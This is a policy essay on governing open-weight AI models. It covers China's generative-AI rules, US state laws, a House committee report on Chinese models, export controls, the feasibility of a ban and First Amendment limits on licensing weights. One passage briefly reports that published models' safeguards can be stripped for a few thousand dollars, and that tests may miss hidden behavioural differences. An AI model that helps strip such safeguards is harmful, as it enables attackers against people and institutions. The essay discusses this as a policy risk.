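China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Özcan and colleagues find that the Measures apply to open and closed models alike and focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. They cover companies that offer AI services to the public in China, such as a host that serves Qwen to Chinese customers. They don't cover a company that only uses a downloaded model internally, and they don't require developers to pass a test before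 publishing weights abroad.

Chinese cybersecurity bodies issued the first two versions of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework as guidance in 2024 and 2025, and version 3.0 followed in September 2026. Such a framework binds developers only where a regulation or a mandatory standard adopts its terms, so the rules that Chinese authorities can enforce still mostly concern services.

China may adopt stricter rules. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for the world to encourage open source, which some observers took as a promise that releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the same speech called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks China wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. Huxiu warns that if Chinese developers commit to European rules, China might respond by restricting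 exports of advanced weights.

If the Chinese government restricted releases, it would probably reduce the supply of strong open-weight models more than any Western law could, because most of the leading developers are Chinese companies that can't easily ignore it. But the restrictions would have to stop publication altogether, since a model that anyone in China can download will soon be available elsewhere.

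### American law and the British gap

President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced federal reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Federal testing is now voluntary for developers. CAISI needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model, but it can download a published one, as it did with GLM-5.2. It can publish a worrying result but can't order anyone to withdraw the model.

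California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report on their risk assessments when they release a model. The law has no exemption for open weights. But its threshold is ten times the EU's, and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B would exceed it only if trained on about 175 trillion tokens. The model therefore probably counts as a systemic-risk model under EU law but not as a frontier model under California's. New York's similar RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027.

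Congress has concentrated on competition with China. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* reported in September 2026 on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. If it became law, the bill would encourage Americans to choose non-Chinese models but would not forbid anyone to publish or run a model.

Britain's AISI is an influential testing body, but it isn't a regulator. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Britain had no specific framework for advanced open-weight models, and they expected a government bill later that year to resemble parts of the EU's Act.

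### The House committees' report

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Over seven months, their investigators obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The investigators also consulted AI developers and received classified briefings.

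The report has five findings:

- American businesses already use Chinese models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
- Companies choose them for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes on the same terms.
- Much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities that its developers extracted from American models.
- China uses open-weight releases to make other countries dependent on its technology, and has begun to charge for it.
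- The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how the models behave.

The committee chairmen compare the situation to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They argue that models are harder to deal with, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product. The evidence for this is good. People who make derivatives often fail to pass on the licence terms, and Anysphere reportedly built a Cursor model on Kimi K2.5 without saying so. The scale of use is less certain, because evidence from three companies can show how businesses adopt these models but not how many do.

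Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees make 12 recommendations, none of which is law. These include an American open-weight initiative, regular testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

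A bill of materials would fill a gap, because a company can't respond to a flaw in a model it doesn't know it uses. It would depend on honest suppliers, though, since a buyer usually can't inspect the weights behind a commercial product. The ban on government use would be fairly easy to enforce, because contractors answer to the agencies that pay them.

These measures would protect American organisations from the models they use, but would do little to stop attackers. The foreword warns that anyone can strip a published model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars, and cites the attacks on South Korean banks. A rule for federal contractors would not have affected those attackers. The recommendations on sharing threat information and strengthening defences are more relevant to that danger.

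### Controlling chips, clouds and hosted models

Some policymakers want to use export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that covered some closed model weights but excluded published ones, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

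Chips are the most established chokepoint. Training Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B probably took around $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, while producing a million tokens with it takes about $1.9 \times 10^{17}$, a hundred million times fewer. A chip shortage can therefore delay the next large model but will hardly stop anyone from running the current one. Still, if chip controls lengthened the capability lag by two months, defenders would gain far more time than they lost when framework support became faster.

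Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still released a strong model by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. An analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief replies that the controls remain effective despite smuggling, and that chips that report their location could nearly end the smuggling. Both may be right, since DeepSeek might have built a better model with more chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes American policy as still undecided between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls strictly.

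Governments could also control access through cloud computing, and American Action Forum notes that export controls have already expanded to cover it. Requiring cloud companies to check who rents an eight-GPU server would make it harder to use the largest models anonymously. Like identity checks by hosts, this would do little about smaller models, and customers could move to a provider in another country.

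Governments can also restrict access to hosted models, which can increase the use of open-weight ones. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. According to Khawam, Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Huxiu reports that the government later withdrew the measure, but that it pushed European companies towards Chinese open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off.

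Controls on published weights would be harder to justify. Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access without stopping domestic misuse. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. That claim is about national power, and a control that fails to keep the United States ahead could still give defenders some extra months.

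### Whether a ban could work

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether governments could implement it, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. The answers depend on what a government bans.

A ban on publishing new weights would be the easiest to enforce, at least against companies in the same country, because the developers of large models are few, well known and have a lot to lose. But, as Hedlin argues, people would still download Chinese models if only American developers had to stop. A ban on hosting or commercial use could also be enforced against foreign models, because the companies that host or use them have offices, customers and auditors. It would push most ordinary users to other models but would not affect private users.

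A ban on possession would be nearly impossible to enforce. A 4-bit copy of a 35-billion-parameter model fits on a memory stick, and searching for copies would intrude on many lawful users.

These difficulties are a weaker argument against a ban than they seem, because a law can be useful without stopping everyone. A ban that prevented the release of one exceptionally dangerous model would be useful even if older models stayed in circulation. To do this, it would have to cover every developer capable of building such a model, so at least the United States and China would have to agree to it.

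Other governments have reasons to resist restrictions on open weights. Huxiu reports that after the June order on Anthropic's models, President Macron of France warned American officials and executives about a country that could turn off access overnight. Open weights protect against that. A country without a leading AI company would give up this protection in exchange for a reduction in risk that depends on whether others comply.

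### Licensing weights and free speech

A government could also require developers to get a licence before publishing weights. In the United States, this might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech and makes it especially hard for officials to require permission before publication. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

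There are precedents on both sides of whether the First Amendment protects model weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that it protects source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Weights differ from source code because an automated process produces them and people don't exchange ideas by reading a trillion parameters. However, researchers do study weights and publish what they learn, and a developer's choices shape a model's output.

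In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court set out what a licensing system for speech needs. The censor must decide quickly and go to court to justify a refusal, and a judge must rule promptly. Applied to model weights, these rules would prevent an agency from blocking a release by never answering. They would also guard against a government refusing licences to models whose political answers it dislikes.

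Speed is the main problem with this approach. CAISI needed 22 days to test GLM-5.2, even without a worst-case test. If a court allowed only a few weeks, the agency might have to approve a model before it understood the risks, and it couldn't reverse the decision once people had downloaded the weights. Wrongly approving a film does much less damage. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring developers to submit a model well before the planned release, so that testing is mostly finished when the legal deadline starts.

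### A safe harbour for American developers

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a bargain to increase the supply of American open-weight models. The leading developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so they can work together against threats such as the copying of their models. A developer that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation.

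The release schedule matters because application developers want to know that a better version is coming. The Manhattan Institute considers irregular American releases a main reason why many people build on Qwen or DeepSeek. If releases were regular, several hosts could compete to sell the American models, which would push prices down towards the cost of computing.

The bargain could distort the evaluations it depends on. A company that would rather keep its models closed would benefit if the models failed, since it could keep the antitrust protection without releasing them, while a government eager to compete with China would want them to pass. The evaluators would need to be independent of both, with the power to demand a worst-case test and to postpone a release without a penalty for the developer.

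Choosing which models to publish is also difficult. An American model no more capable than the best Chinese open-weight one would add little risk, but application developers would have less reason to switch to it. A clearly better model would attract them but also give attackers new capabilities. The proposal is easiest to defend for models that match the Chinese ones in capability and win users through better security, steady updates and terms that companies can rely on.
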